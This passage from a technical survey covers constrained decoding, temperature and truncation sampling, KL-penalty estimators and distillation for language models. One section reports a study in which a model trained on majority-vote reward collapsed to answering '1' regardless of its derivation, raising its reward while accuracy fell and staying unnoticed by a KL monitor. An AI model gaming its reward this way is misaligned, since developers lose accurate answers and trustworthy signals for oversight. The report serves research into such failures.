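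A mask does not even guarantee a valid response. Dang and colleagues point out that a model writing JSON can keep opening braces, each of which the mask allows, until it reaches the length limit without closing any of them.

### Temperature

Temperature sampling also renormalises at every step, although it removes no tokens. It raises each next-token probability to the power α = 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and divides by the sum of the results. Temperatures below 1 shift probability towards the more probable tokens.

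Suppose a response starts with A (probability 0.4) or B (0.6). A has one certain continuation and B has three equally likely ones, so the complete response starting with A has probability 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each. At temperature 0.5, stepwise sampling squares 0.4 and 0.6 to get 0.16 and 0.36, then rescales them, so it chooses A 31 per cent of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the complete responses instead gives 0.16 for the one with A and 0.04 for each of the others. After rescaling, A has a probability of 57 per cent.

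Lowering the temperature has therefore reduced the probability of the most probable response from 40 to 31 per cent, even though it is supposed to favour probable text. As the temperature approaches zero, stepwise sampling becomes greedy decoding and always starts with B, whereas whole-response sampling always starts with A.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two procedures are equivalent, and they show where the formulas differ. Let p run over the probabilities of all complete responses that begin with the current prefix and a candidate token. The weight of the token is

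stepwise: ( Σ p )^α  whole-response: Σ p^α

Lowering the temperature at each step favours tokens with high total probability, even if that total is spread over many unlikely endings, whereas sharpening the distribution over whole responses favours tokens that lead to a few likely endings.

### How far apart the two versions can be

Truncation is the most common use of local normalisation in ordinary text generation. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compares these methods with versions that remove the same tokens but normalise once, over complete texts, and shows that the two versions can rank a pair of texts in opposite orders.

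Suppose top-2 sampling chooses between A (probability 0.5) and B (0.4) as the first token. After A, two tokens have probability 0.5 each. After B, the top two have 0.3 and 0.1, and many others share the rest. The most likely two-token sequence starting with A has an original probability of 0.25, compared with 0.12 for the most likely one starting with B. Local normalisation changes these probabilities to 0.28 and 0.33, reversing their order, because truncation removes 60 per cent of the probability after B and rescaling redistributes it to the two remaining tokens.

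Gareev and colleagues prove two theorems about the size of the difference. Write m_t for the share of probability kept at step t, and M for the total original probability of all texts that survive truncation. The local version gives a text the probability p(y) / (m₁ × … × m_T) and the global version gives it p(y) / M, so

local / global = M / (m₁ × … × m_T)

If every step keeps at least p_min of the probability, both M and the product lie between p_min^T and 1, so the logarithm of their ratio is at most T log(1/p_min) in absolute value. The KL divergence is an average of such logarithms, so it has the same limit in either direction. For top-p sampling, p_min is p. For top-k sampling, it is k divided by the vocabulary size, since the k most probable tokens have at least that much probability in total. For texts of 512 tokens, the limit is about 54 for top-p sampling with p = 0.9, and about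 3,200 for top-k sampling with k = 100 and a vocabulary of 50,432. The top-k divergence should stay well below its limit in practice, because real next-token distributions are far from flat.

The other theorem is that growth in proportion to T does occur for some models. Gareev and colleagues construct a model that either stops after one token or continues with tokens chosen uniformly from the vocabulary. Suppose it does each half the time, and top-k sampling keeps half the vocabulary. The local version still writes a long text half the time. In the global version, each additional token halves the weight of the long texts, so with ten additional tokens the model writes a long text about once in a thousand attempts.

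### An experiment in which local normalisation did better

Gareev and colleagues tested both versions on four open Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The models wrote up to 512 tokens without any real prompt. The researchers tried eight values of k from 5 to 10,000 and eight values of p from 0.01 to 0.99.

They could not sample from the global version directly because M is a sum over too many texts. Instead they used the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which turns samples from one distribution into approximate samples from another by accepting or rejecting proposed replacements. The program draws a complete text from the local version, then proposes a second one as a replacement. It accepts the replacement with probability equal to the second text's product m₁ × … × m_T divided by the first text's, or with certainty if the ratio exceeds 1. After 500 proposals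 it outputs the current text. They collected 200 texts per setting and scored them with MAUVE, which gives a higher score the more closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones. The results for the largest model were typical.

| Truncation | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| k = 100 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| k = 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| p = 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
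| None | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Without truncation the two versions are identical, so the gap in the last row is noise. Most of the other gaps are much larger. The global texts were also shorter and more repetitive, and many consisted of code or licence notices.

Gareev and colleagues conclude that the distortion may be a useful feature of local methods, but the table supports the narrower claim that global truncation damages the text. Given the wide confidence intervals, sampling with no truncation scored about as well as the best local setting on every model, so the experiment gives little evidence that local truncation improves on the model's own distribution.

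One reason for the damage is that models often give high probability to repetitive or dull text, and global normalisation preserves that preference among the surviving texts. The effect of truncation also compounds with length. If truncation keeps 95 per cent of the probability at each of 300 steps of ordinary prose, the product of these shares is about two ten-millionths. For a licence notice that the model has memorised, the product stays close to one. Local normalisation divides by this product, which restores the prose to roughly its original weight relative to the notice, while global normalisation leaves that weight tiny.

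Global truncation samples from the model on the condition that it never picks an unusual token. Few human texts of several hundred words would meet that condition, and people using top-p sampling don't want their text to meet it. People using a grammar do want every response to be valid, so poor results for global truncation are weak evidence against correcting a grammar mask.

Another limit is that the four Pythia models are small by current standards and have had no alignment training. Gareev and colleagues suggest that global sampling might do better with models whose probabilities are better calibrated. The test also covered only open-ended English text and used no human raters. Scores stabilised after about 100 proposals, which the researchers take as a sign the approximation was good enough. But when the weights differ by many orders of magnitude, a chain can also look stable because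 it is stuck on one heavily weighted text.

### Correcting a mask

The simplest correct method is rejection sampling, which draws complete responses from the unmasked model until one is valid. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test files for the SQLite database in a prescribed format. Only 2 of 500 responses were valid, so each valid file took about 250 attempts on average.

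Park and colleagues introduced grammar-aligned decoding in 2024. Its algorithm, ASAp, records each invalid response it samples and subtracts that response's probability from every prefix leading to it. If the three-digit model first writes 111, removing that string's 1/8 lowers the probability of starting with 1 from 1/2 to 3/7. Once the algorithm has found all five invalid strings, the probability reaches the correct value of 1/3. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), this is slow in practice because the algorithm has to discover every error separately, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with length. On the SQLite task, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the correct distribution than samples from plain masking. In the conference version of the same paper, Melcer (2025) proposes accepting some distortion in return for much less computation, and reports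 task performance comparable to that of undistorted methods.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use Metropolis-Hastings instead. Their program starts from a masked sample, cuts it at some position, generates a new ending with the mask on, and accepts or rejects the result. Every intermediate response is valid, so the user can stop at any time. One variant, Restart, always rewrites the whole response and is the algorithm Gareev and colleagues used. In the three-digit example, a chain at 001 accepts a proposed move to 100 half the time, which exactly cancels the mask's bias toward 100.

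After ten steps on program-synthesis tasks, Restart reduced the measured KL divergence about fivefold compared with masking. Variants that cut the response at a random position, or favoured positions where the model was uncertain, reduced it by a factor of two to two and a half. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues then used the samples as starting inputs for a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by running software on many altered inputs. They measured the share of the software's code branches that the fuzzer reached in an hour.

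| Starting inputs | SQLite | XML parser |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise masking | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| ASAp | 29.9% | 11.1% |
| Metropolis-Hastings, ten steps, cuts at uncertain positions | 33.7% | 12.8% |

With two steps, coverage was about the same as with masking, so improving on masking requires several extra generations. Among the three variants, those closer to the model's distribution by KL divergence had lower coverage, though the differences were small.

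### Correcting while the model writes

Metropolis-Hastings has to generate its proposals one after another. Sequential Monte Carlo, which Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed for steering language models, works on several partial responses in parallel. These are called particles. At each step the program

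1. extends every particle by one masked token,
2. multiplies the particle's weight by the share of probability that the mask kept,
3. replaces low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones.

In the three-digit example, masking produces 100 twice as often as 001, but 100 has a weight of 1/4 and 001 has a weight of 1/2, so their total weights are equal. The program already computes the kept shares when it rescales, so calculating the weights takes almost no extra computation.

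In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) measured how much each part of their method helps, using ten particles. The full method adds checks that are too slow to run on every candidate token, such as testing whether the columns in a query belong to the right tables. The scores below are accuracies, except for molecules, which are scored on how closely they resemble a drug.

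| Method | Database queries | Molecules | Planning goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.531 | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Mask | 0.559 | 0.189 | 0.086 |
| Mask and weights | 0.597 | 0.228 | 0.083 |
| Full method | 0.620 | 0.577 | 0.419 |

Applying the weights alone to complete responses raised scores by about four points on queries and molecules but did not improve planning goals. Loula and colleagues call these gains modest and suggest that masking may distort code-like output less than it distorts natural language. Most of the improvement on molecules and goals came from the additional checks and from copying promising particles early. The checks rarely added more than 30 milliseconds per token, but the program also has to generate ten responses to return one.

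Reweighting becomes less efficient as the masked distribution moves away from the correct one. Loula and colleagues note that, without copying particles during generation, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the two. If the divergence grows in proportion to length, as it can for truncation, that number can grow exponentially with length. Copying helps, but a better way of proposing tokens reduces the divergence itself.

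Dang and colleagues build such proposals. Their first method allows a token only if some valid response can still be completed within the token limit, which solves the problem of the unclosed braces. It works for constraints that can be checked by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Their second method also estimates the probability of a valid ending, using a hidden Markov model, a much simpler sequence model, trained to imitate the language model. A program can add up the probabilities of all valid endings exactly under this simpler model, and the total guides the language model's choice of token. Sequential Monte Carlo weights then correct for the imperfect imitation.

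On function calls in JSON, ordinary masking with 16 particles produced valid output 95.4 per cent of the time, and both new methods always did. The hidden Markov model raised accuracy with 16 particles from 69.7 to about 71.5 per cent. On database queries, the benefit depended on the number of particles.

| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
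| Mask with token limit | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| With hidden Markov model | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

The token limit slowed generation by 10 per cent compared with unconstrained sampling, while an ordinary mask slowed it by 8 per cent. The hidden Markov model made generation three to ten times slower, depending on its size, and took a few GPU hours to train. For queries with eight particles, it gained only 0.1 points over the token limit alone.

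*GrammarRL* (2026) instead keeps the mask in place during reinforcement learning. The masked model generates candidate responses, and training updates it using rewards for the complete responses and a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. This aims to teach the model to write well under the mask rather than to recover the original model's distribution over valid responses.

### Sharpening whole responses

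Applying temperature to whole responses means sampling from the power distribution, in which a complete response has probability proportional to p(y | x)^α. Karan and Du were interested in this distribution because some researchers believe that reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of reasoning the model was already likely to produce. If so, sampling from a sharpened base model might give similar results without further training.

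Their sampler uses Metropolis-Hastings with α = 4. It writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25, then makes ten attempts to improve the text so far. In each attempt, it picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to its probability under the power distribution. It then keeps the resulting text and moves on to the next block. For an average answer of 679 tokens, this generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

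In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) use sequential Monte Carlo for the same target. They prove that stepwise sampling at temperature 1/α is the best proposal that does not look ahead, meaning the only one for which a particle's new weight does not depend on the token it draws. The weight is multiplied by the sum of the next-token probabilities, each raised to the power α, so particles lose weight where the model is uncertain. In the example with A and B, stepwise sampling chooses A 31 per cent of the time and B 69 per cent. The next step multiplies the weight by 1 after A and by 1/3 after B, which raises A's share to the correct 57 per cent.

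The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a subset of the MATH benchmark, and generation time relative to ordinary sampling, both as Azizi and colleagues report them.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Time | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 1.0 | 49.6% | 1.0 |
| Stepwise temperature 0.25 | 62.8% | 1.2 | 69.0% | 1.0 |
| Power distribution, Metropolis-Hastings | 70.6% | 28.3 | 74.8% | 18.2 |
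| Power distribution, Power-SMC | 71.5% | 1.6 | 76.1% | 1.5 |

Power sampling came close to GRPO training on similar problems, which gave 74.0 and 78.5 per cent in Karan and Du's tests. It also kept more variety than GRPO and solved more problems when the model could make several attempts. However, stepwise temperature accounts for well over half of the improvement from Metropolis-Hastings, with almost no extra computation. Normalising over whole responses adds another six to eight points. Power-SMC achieves this with little delay because a GPU can extend many particles at once, but total computation still grows with the number of particles.

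The size of the gains also depends on the test set-up. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Karan and Du report 32.9 per cent for ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B and 62.2 per cent for power sampling. For the same model, Azizi and colleagues measured 64.0 per cent with ordinary sampling and 76.2 per cent with Karan and Du's method.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sample Where You Struggle* that Metropolis-Hastings needs so much computation partly because it picks positions to change uniformly, even though the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few clustered points where the next token is uncertain. Their version concentrates its rewriting around those points and skips blocks where the tokens are practically certain.

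On harder problems the advantage may disappear. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling and stepwise sampling at temperature 0.6 both solved 10.0 per cent, and greedy decoding solved 11.1. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling solved 13.8 per cent, against 9.6 for stepwise sampling and 13.3 for greedy decoding. The share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent, and the share without a final answer from 12.2 to 22.4. Repetitive text was also a problem for global truncation in the Pythia experiment. Once a model starts repeating itself, it assigns high probability to each further repetition, so a sampler that favours probable responses is unlikely to break the loop.

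## The KL penalty: equal in value, different in gradient

Unlike normalisation, the KL penalty has the same value whether computed over whole responses or token by token. The two versions differ only in the gradients used to update the model.

### The same value

Write ρ_n for the log-ratio at token n:

ρ_n = log π(y_n | s_n) − log π_ref(y_n | s_n)

By the chain rule, the log-ratio of a complete response is the sum of its ρ_n. At a fixed prefix, the average of ρ_n over the tokens the policy might write next is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Averaging over whole responses therefore gives

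KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ Σ_n KL( π(· | s_n) ‖ π_ref(· | s_n) ) ], with y drawn from π

The prefixes have to be sampled from the policy, because summing next-token divergences over text written by the reference model or a person gives a different quantity.

### Different gradients

Changing the model's parameters changes the log-ratios, and it also changes which responses the policy writes. Write ω_n for ∇ log π(y_n | s_n), the direction that makes token n more likely. REINFORCE, applied to the log-ratio of the response, gives the average of (Σ ρ_m)(Σ ω_n). Differentiating the log-ratios themselves adds only Σ ω_n, which averages to zero. The products with m < n also average to zero, because ω_n has mean zero at any given prefix. The remaining terms are

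sequence level: E[ Σ_n ( Σ_{m ≥ n} ρ_m ) ω_n ]

token level: E[ Σ_n ρ_n ω_n ]

The token-level formula is the exact gradient of each next-token divergence with the prefixes held fixed. It omits the log-ratios of later tokens, so the gradient for an early token does not include that token's effect on the divergence later in the sequence. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) derive this missing term and call the token-level version a partial gradient.

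The two-token model from the section on looking ahead shows what the term does. At each step, the reference model writes A or B with equal probability. Suppose the policy matches the reference on the first token and after a B, but follows an A with another A with probability 5/6.

| Response | Probability under the policy | ρ₁ | ρ₂ | Weight on first token, sequence level | Same, token level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
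| AA | 0.42 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
| AB | 0.08 | 0 | −1.10 | −1.10 | 0 |
| BA | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities for the first choice match the reference exactly, so the token-level gradient doesn't change them. In the sequence-level gradient, an opening A has an average weight of 0.24, the divergence that follows it. Minimising the KL divergence with the sequence-level gradient therefore makes A less likely, because responses that start with B add no divergence.

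The sampled weights of 0.51 and −1.10 are both much larger in magnitude than the average they estimate. In a long response, the weight on an early token includes noise from thousands of later log-ratios. Dropping the future term removes both this noise and the information the term carries.

With the rewards from the earlier example and β = 1, the exact optimum starts with A 43 per cent of the time. Training with the exact reward gradient and the token-level KL gradient settles at 49 per cent, because the combined gradient includes the reward that follows an A but omits the later divergence needed to get it. The refined value model in the earlier section reached 49 per cent for the same reason. The error in the log-odds of A equals the difference in later divergence between the two branches. Weakening the penalty does not remove this error. At β = 0.1 the difference is 0.69, and A gets a probability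 of 0.90 instead of 0.82. The error lowers the penalised objective only slightly in so short an example, but the branches of a long response can differ by much more, and each additional unit of difference multiplies the odds by 2.7.

### Penalty in the reward, penalty in the loss

Developers put the KL penalty in either the reward or the loss. To put it in the reward, as InstructGPT did, they compute the log-ratios of the sampled tokens, treat them as constants, and subtract β times their sum from the score. The learning algorithm then handles the result like any other reward. To put it in the loss, which GRPO made popular, they add a formula for the penalty to the training loss and differentiate it automatically.

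In general, each placement supplies only half of the gradient. If K is an estimate of the divergence computed from a sampled response, then

∇ E[K] = E[ ∇K ] + E[ K · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Automatic differentiation takes the samples as given, so the loss placement produces only the first term. The reward placement produces only the second. The effect of the missing half depends on the estimator. Most code uses one of three, which John Schulman described in a blog post:

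K1 = ρ_n

K2 = ρ_n² / 2

K3 = exp(−ρ_n) − 1 + ρ_n

K1 and K3 both equal the KL divergence on average. Many developers prefer K3 because it is never negative and usually varies less than K1. K2's average differs from the KL divergence, but only slightly when the two models are similar.

| Estimator | Gradient when in the reward | Gradient when in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Full sequence-level gradient | Zero on average |
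| K2 | Not the KL gradient | Token-level gradient |
| K3 | Sequence-level gradient minus the forward KL gradient | Forward KL gradient at each token |

Adding K1 to the loss imposes no penalty, because its derivative, ω_n, averages to zero and contributes only noise. K2 estimates the wrong value, but its derivative, ρ_n ω_n, gives the right token-level gradient. Squaring the log-ratio of the complete response, rather than of each token, gives the sequence-level gradient.

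GRPO puts K3 in the loss. The factor exp(−ρ_n) in its derivative reweights tokens sampled from the policy to match the reference model's probabilities, which gives the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the forward divergence. Tang and Munos, who call this direction "reverse", consider the effect incidental because it comes entirely from a term that Schulman added to reduce noise. Summing over tokens does not give the gradient of the forward divergence between complete responses, because the policy still samples the prefixes.

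Forward KL leads to a different optimum, β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the opening section's example, the reference model gives "Certainly not" a probability of 0.08 and only that answer earns a reward. Treating each answer as a single choice gives these probabilities for it:

| β | Ordinary (reverse) KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
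| 0.1 | 0.9995 | 0.91 |

A weak forward KL penalty preserves far more of the alternatives, because forward KL becomes very large when the policy gives almost no probability to outputs that the reference model often produces.

Putting K3 in the reward is the most dangerous combination. Suppose the policy gives a token a tenth of its reference probability. K1 is then −2.3, so subtracting it raises the token's reward and helps restore its probability. But K3 is +6.7, so subtracting it penalises the token and makes it even rarer.

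The gradient is simple to correct. Putting K3 in both the reward and the loss supplies both halves of the gradient, which makes it correct at the sequence level. For the token level, *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) constructs an estimator called K4. It multiplies the value of K1 by a factor that always equals one but whose derivative is ω_n, so both the value and the token-level gradient are correct.

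### Do the biased forms hurt?

Tang and Munos trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 7,500 MATH problems. With K1 in the loss, the model moved furthest from the reference for a given reward, as the theory predicts. K3 in the loss did about as well as a correct gradient at β = 0.001. They suggest this happened because the policy stayed so close to the reference that the forward and reverse divergences were nearly equal.

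They then tested models that start far apart, training the 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one. Using K3 in the loss barely reduced the sequence-level divergence. The correct token-level gradient reduced it, and the sequence-level gradient reduced it faster. Removing noise helped further, either by dropping the log-ratios of past tokens or by subtracting the average log-ratio of the other responses. This is the cleanest comparison of the two levels, but it used the sequence-level divergence itself as the score, not the quality of the answers.

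In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with four values of β between 0.05 and 1. K1 in the loss made several runs unstable, including all but one of the Llama runs. K3 in the reward made both models collapse partly or completely at every β. Training was stable with K3 in the loss and with K1 in the reward, but K1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was 6 per cent higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19 per cent higher on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16 and 4 per cent.

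These gains do not show that the future term helps, because moving from K3 in the loss to K1 in the reward also changes the divergence from forward to reverse. Using K3 in both places, which gives the correct gradient, also beat using it only in the loss, so the K3 formula itself is not the problem. Shah and colleagues did not test K2, which in the loss would have separated the two changes by giving the reverse direction without the future term. Part of the gain may also come from testing at a sampling temperature of 1. The models trained with K1 in the reward had lower entropy, meaning that they spread their probability over fewer tokens. At that temperature, such models pick fewer unlikely tokens, which can raise accuracy on its own.

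The best penalty was often small. Accuracy fell as β rose, and when Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run without a KL penalty did best. The penalty was more useful when the samples came from a version of the model several updates old. With these older samples, training on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown was unstable without a penalty, and both K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss stabilised it.

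Zhang and Ba argue for a token-level KL penalty. They think that penalizing each token for all later divergence does more harm than good in reasoning tasks, because the traces are long and the rewards reliable. Their method replaces the frozen reference model with an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's recent weights. It also computes the divergence exactly over the most probable tokens at each step and estimates the rest by sampling. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine and measured average accuracy on seven datasets.

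| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| WARP (sequence-level KL, EMA reference) | 10.6% |
| GRPO (K3 in the loss, frozen reference) | 31.2% |
| GRPO with EMA reference | 34.8% |
| EMA reference, near-exact reverse KL | 36.4% |
| Same, with an extra push towards less likely tokens | 42.5% |
| EMA reference, near-exact forward KL | 42.3% |

Their case against sequence-level KL rests largely on the first row. But WARP is a complete alignment method from 2024, so comparing it with GRPO does not isolate the effect of the KL term. The rows that change fewer things are more informative. Forward KL, which GRPO adopted by accident, beat the reverse KL of the stated objective by six points. The extra push in the fifth row began as a gradient bias in an earlier version of the estimator. Zhang and Ba derived a correction, then found that deliberately keeping the bias worked better.

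Both the forward direction and the extra push discourage the policy from concentrating on a few tokens, and the reverse-KL run without the push levelled off at a lower success rate during training. On this task, keeping the policy's outputs varied seems to have mattered more than following the stated objective. Shah and colleagues found the opposite on mathematics, where the lower-entropy models scored higher. Using K1 in the loss or K3 in the reward is plainly an error, but whether K3 in the loss does harm depends on the task.

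### Is long reasoning costly to change?

A KL penalty summed over tokens seems to penalize changes to a long chain of reasoning more than changes to a short answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, build a theory of self-correction on this idea. They divide a response into attempts at a solution, each L tokens long, and short decisions to stop or try again. If every token diverges from the reference by a similar amount, the penalty on an attempt is about L times the penalty on a decision. They conclude that the penalty restrains how the model solves problems but leaves it fairly free to learn when to reject an answer.

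The chain rule does not imply that each token contributes equally to the divergence. Suppose the reference model uses a certain method 10 per cent of the time. A policy that always uses that method but otherwise copies the reference has a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, whether the method takes 20 tokens or 2,000. The divergence grows with length only when the policy keeps making different choices throughout the sequence, as it would with a new writing style.

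The theory also assumes that a decision to retry incurs only a small KL penalty. Under the sequence-level gradient, the penalty on that decision includes the divergence of the whole attempt that follows, so only a decision to stop incurs a small penalty. GRPO uses the token-level gradient, which penalizes each token only for its own divergence, so it penalizes a reasoning token no more than a decision token with the same divergence.

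Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multiplication. After reinforcement learning on four-by-five-digit problems, the model still rejected roughly 40 to 60 per cent of its wrong answers on harder problems. A model trained on demonstrations of reflection rejected almost none. On three-by-nine-digit problems, the first model's accuracy was 34 per cent and the second's was 0 per cent. The results fit the theory, but the experiments did not vary the penalty, and a model may learn to reject errors better by practising on its own.

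A training failure gives stronger evidence that a model can change its final answer while incurring only a small KL penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) studied training without correct answers, in which the model samples eight responses to a problem and earns a reward for agreeing with the majority. Qwen3-1.7B-Base eventually answered "1" to nearly every problem. Its average reward rose from 1.35 to almost 2, the maximum, while its accuracy fell from 44 to 2.4 per cent, about the share of problems whose answer is 1. In one example, the response correctly derives a sum of −5/3 but gives 1 as its answer.

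As the earlier argument about the penalty predicts, the divergence rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens. The KL penalty for the whole response stayed low even as accuracy approached zero, so a developer who monitored only that total could have missed the collapse. Ye and colleagues explain that K3 is never negative, so changes at many reasoning tokens add up, while a changed answer incurs the penalty at only a few positions.

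Changes at only a few positions can still add a lot to the divergence. If the reference model gives "1" a probability of one in a million after the derivation of −5/3, forcing that answer adds 13.8. At the β of 0.005 that Ye and colleagues used, the resulting penalty is only 0.07, against a reward of 1 for joining the majority. The penalty would not cancel that reward until the divergence reached 200, which is enough for extensive changes to the reasoning too. So the penalty was probably too weak to determine where the collapse happened.

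Other runs by Ye and colleagues suggest that the reward caused the collapse. Training with correct answers stayed stable, even though those runs had just as few answer tokens. Blocking the gradient on the answer tokens prevented the collapse. Training also stayed stable when they let through a quarter of the reward gradient on those tokens, but it degraded slowly with half and collapsed quickly with three-quarters.

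The K3 estimator may also have made recovery harder. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and the collapsed policy gives it 0.0001. The pull back towards that answer has a weight of about 9,900, but it acts only when the policy samples the answer. Each batch contained 1,024 responses, so at this level of collapse about nine batches in ten would include no such sample, and the penalty would do almost nothing in those batches. Ye and colleagues did not vary β or penalize answer tokens more heavily, either of which would show how much the small penalty on the answer contributed.

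## Learning from demonstrations and teachers

Distillation trains a student language model to imitate a teacher model. Developers use it to pass a large model's abilities to a smaller one or to merge several specialised models. In the simplest form, the teacher generates responses and the student trains on them with the next-token log loss. On average, this loss equals KL(π_T ‖ π), the forward KL divergence between the teacher's and student's distributions over complete responses, plus the entropy of the teacher π_T, which training cannot change. Unlike the KL penalty, this objective has the same gradient at the token and sequence levels, because the teacher's text does not depend on the student's parameters.

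After training, the student has to continue its own text. If it writes a token the teacher would not have written, the new prefix may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes further mistakes more likely. Researchers call this problem exposure bias. It also occurs in robotics, where a self-driving car that learned from human drivers may drift a little and then fail to return to its lane.

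### Errors that grow with length

If the student can represent the teacher, the log loss keeps this drift under control. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, start from an earlier result about choosing the student from N candidate models, one of which equals the teacher. After training on n responses, with probability at least 1 − δ,

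D² ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n

Here D² is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√π(y | x) − √π_T(y | x))² over all complete responses. For any score between 0 and 1, the student's expected score is at most D below the teacher's. With a million candidates, 10,000 responses and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.06, regardless of response length. The bound covers the whole response, so the error it allows per token shrinks as responses get longer.

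The guarantee fails when the student cannot represent the teacher, which is usually the case when a small student learns from a large teacher. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, for responses of length T, the log loss can select a model whose squared distance from the teacher is about T times that of the best candidate, and more data does not help.

Suppose responses have 100 tokens. The teacher starts with A 99 per cent of the time and B 1 per cent of the time, and always continues each opening the same way. Two students copy the teacher's first-token probabilities. Student 1 also copies the continuation after A, but after B it gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 0.1. Student 2 copies the continuation after B, but after A it gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 0.98.

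| Candidate | Loss above the teacher's own | Responses with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.28 | 1% |
| Student 2 | 1.98 | 86% |

Training selects Student 2 because responses that start with B, though rare, each add about 228 to Student 1's loss. Student 2 is only slightly wrong at each token after A, but it has to get 99 of them right in a row, which happens 14 per cent of the time.

The log loss is already an exact whole-response objective here, so rewriting it at the sequence level would not change which student it selects. But the loss has no upper limit, so a few very improbable responses can outweigh all the others. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, avoids this. It compares the probabilities that two candidates give to each complete response and replaces the logarithm of their ratio with a function that stays between −1 and 1. In the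 example, this limits the B responses' contribution to the average to at most 0.01, and the method selects Student 1. The selected model's error is within a constant factor of the best candidate's, regardless of response length. However, the method is impractical for large networks because it needs a nested search over pairs of models.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that every method that minimises a sum of token losses has a worst case in which the error grows in proportion to T. But in that worst case the best candidate has an error of 2^−T, which is still negligible when multiplied by T. The proof also assumes separate parameters for each position, whereas a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. For a simplified class of language models, they show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm of any kind can stop the error from growing with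 length.

A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities can cap each token's loss by mixing a small share of the teacher's probability into the student's before taking the logarithm, but this doesn't remove the factor of T.

### Training on the student's own text

On-policy distillation deals with exposure bias directly. The student writes the responses, and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities at every prefix the student reaches. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5 all use such a stage.

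The sequence-level version minimises KL(π ‖ π_T), the reverse KL divergence between complete responses. This is the KL penalty with the teacher as the reference model and no reward. The token-level version minimises

E[ Σ_t D( π_T(· | s_t), π(· | s_t) ) ], with prefixes drawn from π

where D is any divergence between next-token distributions, and the gradient treats the prefixes as fixed. If D is reverse KL, the two objectives have the same value, but the token-level gradient leaves out the future log-ratios described in the previous section.

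Zucchet and Linderman (2026) point out in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that a whole-response divergence also determines whose text the student trains on. Forward KL averages over the teacher's responses, and reverse KL averages over the student's. At the token level, developers can combine text from either model with either direction of KL.

| Text written by | Token-level divergence | Relation to a whole-response KL divergence |
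|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Forward KL | Same value, same gradient |
| Student | Reverse KL | Same value, different gradient |
| Teacher | Reverse KL | No match |
| Student | Forward KL | No match |

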